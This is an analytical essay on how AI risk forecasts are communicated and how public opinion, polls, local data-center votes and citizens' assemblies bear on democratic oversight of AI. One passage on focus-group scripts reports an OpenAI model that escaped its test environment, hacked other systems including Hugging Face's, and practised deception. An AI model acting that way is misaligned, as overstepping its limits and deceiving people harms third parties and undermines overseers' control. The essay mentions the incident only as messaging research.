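Words for probabilities cover wide ranges, so a word like "unlikely" is clearer with a number beside it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses "unlikely" for anything from 0 to 33 percent. By that definition, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the AI researchers' 5 percent and the AI safety leaders' 25 percent are all "unlikely", although the highest is more than 60 times the lowest. Readers also have their own definitions of these words. In an international test of the panel's statements, people interpreted them more accurately when the number appeared beside the word every time than when they had to look it up in a separate table.

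Some evidence favors words and pictures over numbers. The Bundesbank's *A KISS for central bank communication in times of high inflation* (2025) describes a survey experiment that showed people the European Central Bank's inflation outlook as numbers, words or pictures. Words guided their expectations toward the bank's 2 percent target better than numbers did, and a simple picture did best. In the research paper of the same name, reassuring wording without figures had the largest effect on short-term expectations. But the experiment measured how far people moved toward a target, and there is no such target for AI. A reassuring phrase can also move people without teaching them what the forecast is.

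Few people know what to make of a small probability given on its own. A comparison can help, but how big the risk looks depends largely on which comparison the writer chooses. Five percent can accurately be described as about 15,000 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning, or as less than a third of the chance of rolling a five with one die. A risk ladder, a chart that places a risk among others from rare to common, has the same weakness, because people see its numbers just before they judge the risk and can anchor on them.

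Comparisons work better between levels of the same risk than between different risks. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, communicators told people only that the absolute risk was low, not that it was 100 to 1,000 times the region's normal level. British newspapers mentioned lightning in 136 articles about Covid vaccines, probably to make rare side effects sound acceptable, but people who wanted to understand their own risk from the virus found it more useful to compare that risk with other people's. For AI, the equivalent would be to compare an estimate with the same researchers' estimate from a year earlier, or with another group's answer to the same question.

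### The same 5 percent, written three ways

Here is the best-known estimate of AI risk, from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in three versions:

- **Percentage:** "AI researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it."
- **Odds:** "AI researchers think there is a 1 in 20 chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it."
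- **Range, source and spread:** "Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it run from below 1 percent to above 10 percent. In a 2023 survey, half of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered this question said 5 percent or less, and at least four in ten said 10 percent or more. About 15 percent of the researchers invited took part. Superforecasters, who considered only extinction by 2100, gave a median of 0.38 percent. Nobody has a track record on questions like this."

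An AI risk estimate of 5 percent, given without any information about the evidence behind it, looks like a measurement that the whole field accepts. In experiments on Covid statistics, people who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence trusted a figure about as much as people who were told the evidence was good. Readers of the AI estimate will probably treat it like a figure from a medical trial.

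A risk may sound more alarming as odds than as a percentage. People generally see more risk in "1 in 20 people" than in "5 percent", and more again in "10 in 200". However, when researchers showed graduates examples of rare events and asked them to produce their own odds, their estimates were far lower. Odds of "1 in 20" also leave unclear what the 20 refers to. In medicine it refers to patients, and the standard advice is to say so by writing that 5 in every 100 people will have the side effect. The same wording would mislead readers about extinction, because 5 in every 100 people dying is a certain disaster that kills about 400 million people. A 5 percent chance of extinction means that most likely nobody dies of it, but possibly everybody does.

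The third version suggests that experts don't know, which is roughly right. But at about 80 words, it is long enough that an editor will cut it, and readers can pick out whichever figure suits them. If there is room for only one sentence, the best choice is the one that mentions half of researchers and four in ten, because it gives a number, a source and some of the disagreement.

Most studies find that giving a numerical range leaves trust in the communicator largely intact, while vague phrases such as "there is some uncertainty" can lower it. Very wide ranges are an exception. People who read Covid death projections with a large range trusted scientists less than people who read a single figure. Estimates of AI risk also span a very wide range, from below 1 percent to above 10 percent, so reporting them honestly may well reduce trust.

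### A median or the whole spread

Climate scientists agree far more than AI researchers do, and climate communicators have built a strategy on that agreement. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposed that people who learn how strongly scientists agree become more likely to believe in climate change, and then to worry about it and support action.

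The largest test of this idea supports the first step, a change in people's estimates of scientific agreement, much more than the later ones. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of 10,527 people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. This raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10, and their worry moved by about 0.05, a change small enough to be chance. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. It worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less, which is encouraging for anyone who expects distrustful people to reject it.

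*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (Kerr and Wilson, 2018) reports an experiment with 696 psychology students in New Zealand. Some read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, some read that 63 percent do, and some read neither message. Beforehand, the students had guessed about 79 percent. Afterward, the first group guessed 92 percent and the second 67 percent. Their own belief in human-caused climate change was nearly the same, at 5.47 and 5.44 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.44 among students who read neither message. Most of the students already accepted climate change, which may have left little room for change.

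The result was different for genetically modified food. Students who read that 97 percent of food scientists consider it safe raised their estimate of scientific agreement from 57 to 87 percent, and ended up somewhat more convinced of its safety than the control group (4.37 against 4.02). But Kerr and Wilson chose 97 percent to match the climate message, and acknowledge that it probably isn't the true level of agreement. So a consensus message can change beliefs where people have no firm view, whether or not the consensus is real. Most people have no firm view on the probability of extinction from AI, so a false impression of agreement is especially risky there.

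The phrase "experts say 5 percent" gives the impression that experts agree on the level of AI risk, much as 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. But the 5 percent figure is the median of widely scattered guesses, and hardly any readers will know the difference.

The obvious remedy is to report that experts disagree, and studies of science communication have tested the effects of doing so. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications with 68 experiments and nearly 39,000 participants. Messages that presented uncertainty as disagreement among experts never had a positive effect and accounted for most of the negative effects in the review. Ranges and probabilities had only positive or null effects. However, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in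 Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which covers 43 articles, found that both disagreement (−0.12 standard deviations) and numerical uncertainty (−0.15) made people's attitudes slightly less favorable. Neither affected how credible people found the message.

These effects are small. A drop of 0.12 puts the typical person who reads about disagreement at the 45th percentile of other readers. More importantly, Gustafson and Rice count an effect as negative when people believe a message less, find it less credible or are less inclined to follow it. If experts do disagree, believing the message less is the correct response. Leaving out the disagreement to avoid this "negative effect" keeps readers more confident than the evidence justifies.

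How a writer describes the disagreement also matters. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a source is less credible when half of the experts assert something and the other half deny it than when all the experts agree that the matter is uncertain. AI experts agree on some things. In the tournament on existential risk, for instance, both specialists and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an imaginary budget for reducing such risks. A writer could start with that agreement and then give each group's estimates. This would be accurate and probably easier to take in than an account that presents only their disagreement.

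Explaining why experts differ also helps. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* points out that people can attribute disagreement to the experts, who may be biased or incompetent, or to the subject, which may be too complex for anyone to forecast well. Readers have less reason to suspect bad faith if a writer explains that much of the dispute over AI is about how fast the world will change. Strong agreement among experts can also arouse suspicion. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe a study in which stronger expert agreement raised support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who didn't, perhaps because it looked like collusion.

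### Near dates and distant ones

A single date for AGI is likely to be wrong even if the forecasters are good. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey imply only a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. If a headline said "Experts expect AGI by 2050", then by that estimate AGI would probably not arrive in time, and people who remembered the headline would think the experts had been wrong.

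Nobody seems to have measured how much trust people lose when an AI forecast fails, so the nearest evidence comes from Covid. Batteux and colleagues told some people that a vaccine was effective, and told others the same but included the uncertainty. Everyone then read that the vaccine was less effective than they had first heard. People who had received the confident version lost more trust in the government and became less willing to get vaccinated. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment by Gretton in which reminding people that Covid guidance had changed made them see experts as less credible, unless they had first read that such changes are expected and are a sign of scientific progress.

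The scenario *AI 2027* was named for a year earlier than its authors' median forecasts. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, most people will remember the title, not those forecasts. The authors have since shortened their timelines, so the title may yet look prescient, but that wouldn't show that it described their original views well.

Forecasts of AI have mostly been too slow, so a writer who avoids near dates for fear of looking foolish can do more damage than one who predicts too early. In December 2024, researchers forecast that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in about 2054. A student who began a mathematics doctorate relying on that forecast had good reason to feel misled within two years. People who rely on a date that is too late can lose their chance to prepare, which is a greater harm than the credibility a forecaster loses by predicting too early.

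Near dates don't seem to alarm people much more than distant ones (responses differed little in the experiment with 2026, 2030 and 2060), so a communicator gains little by choosing the most dramatic year. It is better to give the probabilities for two or three years, define what is being forecast, and say which month the forecast was made. For example: "In spring 2026, the median expert on one panel gave AI a 20 percent chance of outperforming top professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2039, and a 40 percent chance by 2050. Forecasts like this have changed by a decade or more within a year, and this one may too."

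### Extinction or present harms

Some critics think that warnings about extinction mislead by drawing attention away from harms that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The critics argue that biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation have identifiable victims, while extinction is speculative. Because public attention and research money are limited, they say, focusing on extinction can leave less of both for these harms. They also argue that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical catastrophe than the products they are selling.

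Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep differences in writing from affecting the results.

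Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. In the third study, which included all three measures, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two as about equal.

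Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised the perceived capability of AI to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The only result pointing to a reduction came from the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms dropped by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in the second study looks very unlikely.

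This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence against the critics' wider argument. Participants answered the questions soon after reading a handful of headlines, and they could say they were worried about both kinds of risk without choosing between them. A legislature with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, does have to choose, and a survey of individuals can't show how it would do so. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or", which seems right for a newspaper article but doesn't settle what a parliament should do first.

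Some campaigners have stopped leading with extinction because it doesn't mobilize people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. From each set of four, people chose the message most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the extinction messages would have moved anyone on their own.

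Trippenbach and colleagues want to use people's everyday concerns to build demand for policies that also reduce catastrophic risks. They recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots, "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. That account of how people think is well supported, but the method is a poor way to inform them because it depends on readers overestimating how often these tragedies happen. It can also mislead politicians. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children hasn't endorsed limits on frontier AI development, and a campaign that counts the signature as support for such limits misrepresents the parent's view.

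Describing a real incident can both persuade and inform people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. This convinced many liberals but not conservatives. The second script replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, and practiced deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and those who had thought catastrophic risks far-fetched found them plausible after hearing about it.

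Focus groups are small, and the second script differed in other ways, such as admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction. Still, participants had a better reason to change their minds in the second round, because the escape is evidence that models can behave this way, while a famous man's warning is mainly evidence of what he thinks. To inform people fully, the script would also need to include how many tests ended without an escape and how much damage the model did. In the first round, participants supported all six policies tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners for those policies have little need to exaggerate the danger.

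### Who gives the warning

The people who know most about advanced AI often work for the companies that sell it. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* describes an experiment in which participants rated their trust in a scientist who disagreed with another scientist's claim. Trust averaged 5.52 when the dissenter had relevant expertise and 3.39 when the expertise was unrelated. A vested interest lowered trust from 4.95 to 3.96. Expertise mattered about twice as much as the conflict of interest, and there was no sign that one changed the effect of the other. If this carries over to AI, people would probably trust an insider with a stake more than a disinterested amateur but less than a disinterested expert.

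In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that Americans view AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general, so they may trust AI experts less to begin with. Opinions of AI scientists were also less politicized, so AI scientists have a better chance than climate scientists of reaching both parties.

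Some critics suspect that AI companies' warnings are self-serving. According to an opinion article in The Wire Science, companies warn of a hypothetical threat because doing so takes less sacrifice than dealing with the harm AI is already doing to people. Other critics regard the warnings as a form of advertising, because a company that says its product might be powerful enough to end civilization is also telling investors and customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

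AI companies can benefit from warning about AI risk, which is a good reason to discount their warnings but doesn't show that the warnings are false. Companies can also lose by issuing them. A chief executive who calls for slower development invites regulation and frightens some customers, and statements against the speaker's own interest usually deserve extra belief. Since the incentives point both ways, readers can't infer much from the fact that a company issued a warning. It is more useful to check whether people with nothing to sell agree. On extinction they partly do, since academic researchers take the risk seriously but superforecasters estimate a much lower probability.

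A writer who quotes an executive on AI risk should mention the executive's stake and add an estimate from someone without one. It is unclear whether this changes what readers believe. In April 2026, Zhang (2026) had 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system. With only about 105 people per source, the experiment could detect large differences between sources but would probably miss modest ones. The raw data are public.

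### What central banks have learned

For a long time central banks hardly tried to talk to the public, but they have spent the past three decades learning how. In 1987 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, joked that he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence". In 2018 a later chairman, Jerome Powell, opened a press conference with a plain-English summary. The Bank of Jamaica has released music videos about its inflation target.

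Technical announcements barely reach households. When the Federal Reserve adopted a new strategy, slightly more Americans than usual reported hearing news about monetary policy, but only for a few days. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues found in *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations* that people who had heard the news were no more likely than others to identify the strategy correctly. A single simple figure works much better, at least for a few months. In an experiment with nearly 20,000 Americans, Coibion and colleagues found that the effects of figures about the future, such as the inflation target, lasted slightly longer than those of the latest inflation rate. People with low incomes and less education discounted a newspaper article more than others did, so a message sent only through the press may miss many of the people who most need it.

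*Central Bank Communication with the General Public* (Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and sees "some promise" but many challenges. If central banks, with large budgets and a single number to explain, find it hard to communicate with the public, people trying to explain AI risk will need a short message and a lot of repetition.

No one can repeat a number about AI with the authority of a central bank repeating its 2 percent inflation target, because no government or company has taken responsibility for meeting a date for AGI or keeping extinction risk to an acceptable level. Companies have the best information but an obvious stake in what the public expects. Forecasters have less of a stake, but they have no official standing and they disagree. The evaluation group METR comes closest. Its regular measurements of how long a task AI can complete resemble a published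 inflation rate, but they cover only what AI can do now, and few households have heard of them.

A public body could help by asking the same experts the same questions every few months and publishing the range of answers. It would have to be careful with repetition. Repetition works for a central bank, which wants expectations to stay where they are, but if this body published "2050" year after year, people might hold on to the date long after the evidence had changed. John Krebs, who led Britain's Food Standards Agency through several crises in the 2000s, had a routine that suits this problem better than a slogan. He told people what the agency knew, what it didn't know, what it was doing to find out and what they should do in the meantime, and he warned them that the advice might change.

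## What do these expectations mean for democratic oversight of AI?

Large majorities of Americans want the government to make AI safer, even if that slows its development. Few of them base their vote on the issue, though, and most distrust both the companies and the officials who would have to act. Voters have acted where AI places a visible burden on their area, as data centers do. It is harder to say whether governments should follow public expectations about AI risk, because the public has a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable than to estimate how large the risk is.

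### What Americans ask for

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll that found widespread concern about human survival, 91 percent of adults thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9 percent opposed it.

The poll also offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. The remaining 23 percent chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Earlier that month, CBS News had reported the same preference for slowing down over stopping.

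Fortune reports that only about half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called promoting innovation a highly important job for the government, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with countries like China. By comparison, eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

Most Americans don't trust AI companies to do this work themselves. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who have none. AIPI is a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. The day before Quinnipiac published its results, President Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves through voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, according to Claims Journal's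 *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

### Why a poll majority may not move a government

A politician risks little by ignoring an 86 percent majority if hardly anyone in it will base their vote on the issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, cites an April Fox News poll that asked people to name the country's most important issue in their own words. At most 1 percent named AI. Voters may have come to care more about AI since then. By October, Claims Journal was calling it a key issue in the midterm elections, with candidates from both parties running against its expansion.

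Poll questions also tend to leave out a policy's downsides. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards and a Gallup question about rules for AI safety and data security do mention one, slower development. In the Gallup poll, 80 percent would keep the rules and 9 percent would put speed first. But most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, so for them a slowdown is a benefit. A harder test of support would name something they'd be sorry to lose, such as an earlier cancer drug or the American lead over China.

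In the September Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent said it was important to stay ahead of China, and 77 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop, so at least 46 percent of Americans must want both (69 + 77 − 100). Those views could be consistent if people think the US lead is big enough to lose some of it, or that China would slow down too. But legislators need to know which goal people would give up, and as Claims Journal notes, the poll doesn't show this. The closest thing to a direct test is a Fox News poll (Balara 2025), in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording may have widened that margin, since few people will say they are against being careful.

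Support for a halt depends a lot on what alternatives a poll offers. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 percent of Americans favored a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. In the Quinnipiac poll a year later, less than half that share, 30 percent, chose "stop". Verasight asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, attributed it to "some experts", and called it temporary. Quinnipiac also let people choose slowing down, which many who would accept a pause presumably prefer. Someone who saw only the Verasight figure could conclude that most Americans want to halt AI development.

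People on opposite sides of an issue can settle arguments about a poll's wording by running the poll together. In September 2024, AIPI and an economist who opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, jointly polled 1,018 likely voters in the state. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* (2024) gives the result in its title. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

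Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to vote for. Labow reports that 23 percent trust the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither. Only 31 percent approve of how Trump is dealing with AI. Many Americans also evidently want the government to regulate AI more but doubt that it can do so well. In March 2026, 74 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. But 63 percent of voters in a Fox News poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly, and that share has hardly changed since 2023.

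Agreement also weakens when questions get specific. Democrats and Republicans both want AI regulation, but a Fox News poll (2026) found voters split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate it with other countries, with six in ten Democrats in favor and six in ten Republicans preferring to act independently. This matters particularly for extinction risk, because an American slowdown would reduce that risk less if other countries kept developing AI.

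### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that opponents mention utility bills, water use and air pollution.

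These results fit the national polls. The share of Americans who would oppose a data center in their own community rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September. In March, 72 percent cited electricity costs as a reason and 64 percent cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026).

A ballot measure removes most of the obstacles that keep a poll majority from becoming policy. Voters don't have to care about data centers more than the cost of living, because they vote on that question directly. They don't have to trust a party either, and they can see the cost on their electricity bills. Measures like these tend to get on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so a near sweep in 41 places doesn't mean nearly every town in the country would vote the same way.

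It's less clear whether people were voting on AI. Free Systems cites the writer Matthew Yglesias's argument that people oppose data centers mostly because they don't want large buildings nearby. AIPI's study gives some evidence against this. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when voters could choose safety standards instead, so perhaps a third of those who backed a ban did so because it was the only way offered to ask for AI rules. But any attractive alternative would draw some people away from a ban, so a third is probably too high.

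Whatever the motive, a local ban is a poor tool for reducing catastrophic risk, because a company can build in the next county and train the same model there. In November, voters gave local governments clear instructions about electricity and water but gave Congress very little guidance about the risk of extinction.

### What local officials expect

Some of the officials who now have to deal with data centers gave their views on AI a few years earlier. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, reaching 524 in 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it.

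Most expected AI to bring more surveillance (83 percent) and more misinformation (69 percent) between 2025 and 2050, and 53 percent expected it to threaten American democracy. But 62 percent expected it to have a positive effect on innovation. More expected AI to reduce local jobs (48 percent) than to increase them (17 percent).

Their long-run expectations changed a lot in one year:

| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
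|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI should be regulated, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI should be regulated, Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Expectations about the year 2100 turned from even to strongly negative within a year, so they are not anchored in the economists' sense. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT, but they think further jumps in support for regulation are likely as AI advances.

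Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about what AI would do, but disagreed more about policy. Officials' expectations alone also didn't determine which policies they wanted. Many expected job losses, and 76 percent thought retraining programs would be beneficial, but 58 percent rejected a universal basic income. So giving every official the same forecast probably wouldn't resolve most of their disagreements about policy.

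Fifty-two percent of them felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed. Fifty-seven percent thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, though they were probably thinking of software for city services rather than an application to build a data center.

### Whose expectations should guide policy?

The argument for officials deferring to forecasters is that the chance of an AI catastrophe is a question of fact, and governments don't poll the public about how much weight a bridge can carry. The arguments against it are that how much risk to accept is a question of values, that the experts disagree with each other, and that many of them have money or a career at stake.

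Deferring to experts makes sense for forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Experts have usually underestimated AI progress, but the public has underestimated it even more, so an official planning job training for 2030 should start from the experts' forecasts. Deference is much harder to justify for extinction, because no group has a record of forecasting it. An official would also have to choose which group to defer to, since the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent and the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent.

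A policy decision can depend on whether policymakers use superforecasters' or specialists' estimates of extinction risk. Suppose a law would slow AI down and cut that risk by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 3 million lives by the superforecasters' estimate (0.0038 × 0.1 × 8 billion) and 24 million by the specialists'. Suppose also that each year of delay leads to 1.15 million more deaths, which is the gap between the median expert's forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with slow and with rapid AI progress. The law would then save more lives than it lost if the delay were less than three years on the superforecasters' figure, or less than about 21 years on the specialists'. The one-tenth reduction is hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out nearly everything else AI might do, but it shows that policymakers can't simply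 follow the forecasters until the forecasters agree more.

Even if forecasters agreed, the calculation would still contain a value judgment. It counts a death from malaria the same as a death in human extinction, and it gives no weight to the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. Some people would spend far more to prevent extinction than to prevent the same number of separate deaths, while others would put people who are dying now first. Forecasters have no special authority on that question, so acceptable risk does seem to be a value judgment.

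But people's answers to a poll reflect their forecasts as well as their values. The public expects smaller benefits from AI than experts do, and someone who expects no new medicines from it has one less reason to oppose slowing it down. Some of the 77 percent who want AI companies to slow down or stop may hold that view because of a forecast, which could be mistaken. Officials can't tell from the poll how many would change their minds if they shared the experts' expectations.

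Disagreement among experts about extinction is a reason for officials to plan for a range of probabilities and to leave the final decision with people who answer to voters, but it doesn't make the public's estimates any more accurate. Similarly, a patient whose two doctors disagree about a diagnosis wouldn't ask other patients for one, but does have more reason to weigh the options personally, because nobody can promise that one of them is correct.

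The experts' stake in AI is mainly a reason to discount the views of company staff, not those of academics or superforecasters. The public should have a say because it has a stake too. A truck driver who may lose his job to a self-driving truck isn't a neutral forecaster of automation, but he should still have a say in decisions about it.

The same reasoning counts against letting companies write the policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proposals for sharing the gains from AI, including public wealth funds. Free Systems compares such a plan to a settlement offer made by one side before negotiations begin, and argues that lasting social contracts come out of political conflict. In this view, companies would help more by publishing data on how people use AI and whose work it displaces, so that the people affected could use it when they bargain.

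Americans seem to want independent experts in charge of AI. In the survey by Bryson Gillette, they preferred that scientific bodies and regulators make decisions about advanced AI, and companies ranked fourth. Inflation policy shows one way to divide the work. In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. For AI, a legislature could set the level of risk it will tolerate, and an independent agency could judge whether a model exceeds it. But nobody can measure the chance of extinction, so the agency would have to use stand-ins, such as whether a model can copy itself or help someone build a weapon.

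### Will present attitudes last?

Today's opinions are arguably a poor guide to what people will think once AGI exists. People who answer polls now are judging chatbots, which mostly wait for instructions and don't pursue goals of their own. They might react quite differently to an AI that plainly pursued its own goals. Attitudes to Covid changed within weeks in early 2020, partly because the first people to become alarmed told everyone they knew.

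This seems right about how strongly people would react but less convincing about the direction. Most people already say they are worried, so a sudden event would be more likely to change how much they care about the issue than which side they take. The local officials' shift between 2022 and 2023 was one such fast change, and a chatbot probably caused it.

McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, though it wasn't on Gallup's list of voters' top issues when he wrote. He reasons that AI capabilities double about every four months, so the best models will be around 250 times more capable by the election, and that people will then feel the disruption personally. Eight doublings do give a factor of 256, but a model that scores 250 times higher on some measure won't necessarily cause 250 times the disruption.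 He argues more convincingly that the longer Congress waits, the more likely it is to respond to a crisis with a hasty law that neither protects people nor preserves America's lead in AI.

Free Systems expects the real backlash only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI for it. The essay calls this threshold arbitrary but bases it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote for the president's party by about one point. A two-point loss would have been enough to reverse the 2024 result. The effect could spread well beyond those who lose jobs, since voters judge the economy partly by how people like them are doing.

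But unemployment may be the wrong measure to watch. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected it to reach only 6 percent in 2030 and 2050 even if AI progress is rapid, while the share of adults in the labor force falls much further. People who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed, so AI could push millions out of work without meeting the trigger. The November votes are also some evidence that people can get angry about electricity bills before they get angry about jobs.

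A backlash might not be bipartisan. Some observers expect Republicans to become the party of faster AI and Democrats the party of AI safety, and fear that evidence would then matter little, as has happened with climate change. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction risk from AI is an early sign of such a split. But the AP-NORC poll found that similar shares of both parties want AI kept under human control.

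### Asking people after they have studied the question

If opinions are uninformed now and may change abruptly later, governments could help people form considered views before then. The cheapest method is to brief people before surveying them. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, did this with 1,202 adults, and its briefing included experts' concerns about highly capable AI. Such a briefing is little more than the mock news articles used in information experiments, so its effects may not last.

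Deliberative polls go further by asking a representative sample for their opinions both before and after they receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on the rules in Colorado's law on AI that makes decisions about things like jobs and housing. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people.

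Another such poll, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf, took place a month later with 503 people in the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve an action before the agent completes it. In an earlier forum on chatbots, the views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't also moved closer together, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

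So informed people seem to want conditions on AI more than a ban, and Americans tell pollsters the same. But the organizers choose the questions. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the forum on agents. It was about how to develop and deploy agents, so anyone who thought companies should not build them at all had little chance to win that argument.

A citizens' assembly gives its members more control over the agenda. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and able to give up four days. The organizers chose 40 by a weighted lottery that balanced age, sex, education and politics. Members spent the first day learning about AI,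 then picked the issues they thought mattered most and wrote proposals without using AI.

The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and support for people changing careers. In the questionnaire beforehand, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Loss of control as such was not among the five issues the assembly chose, although its general message called for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously. Perhaps members thought other problems were more urgent, or found them easier to write proposals about. Either way, a concern that ranks high in a survey may get less attention from people who have four days to decide what to propose.

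Only about 2.5 percent of the people invited were willing to take part. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents, and a smaller share placed themselves on the political right (6.8 percent, compared with 11.2 percent of everyone who answered the questionnaire). The lottery corrected part of this imbalance, but it couldn't correct for how interested the volunteers were in AI or how much they liked meetings.

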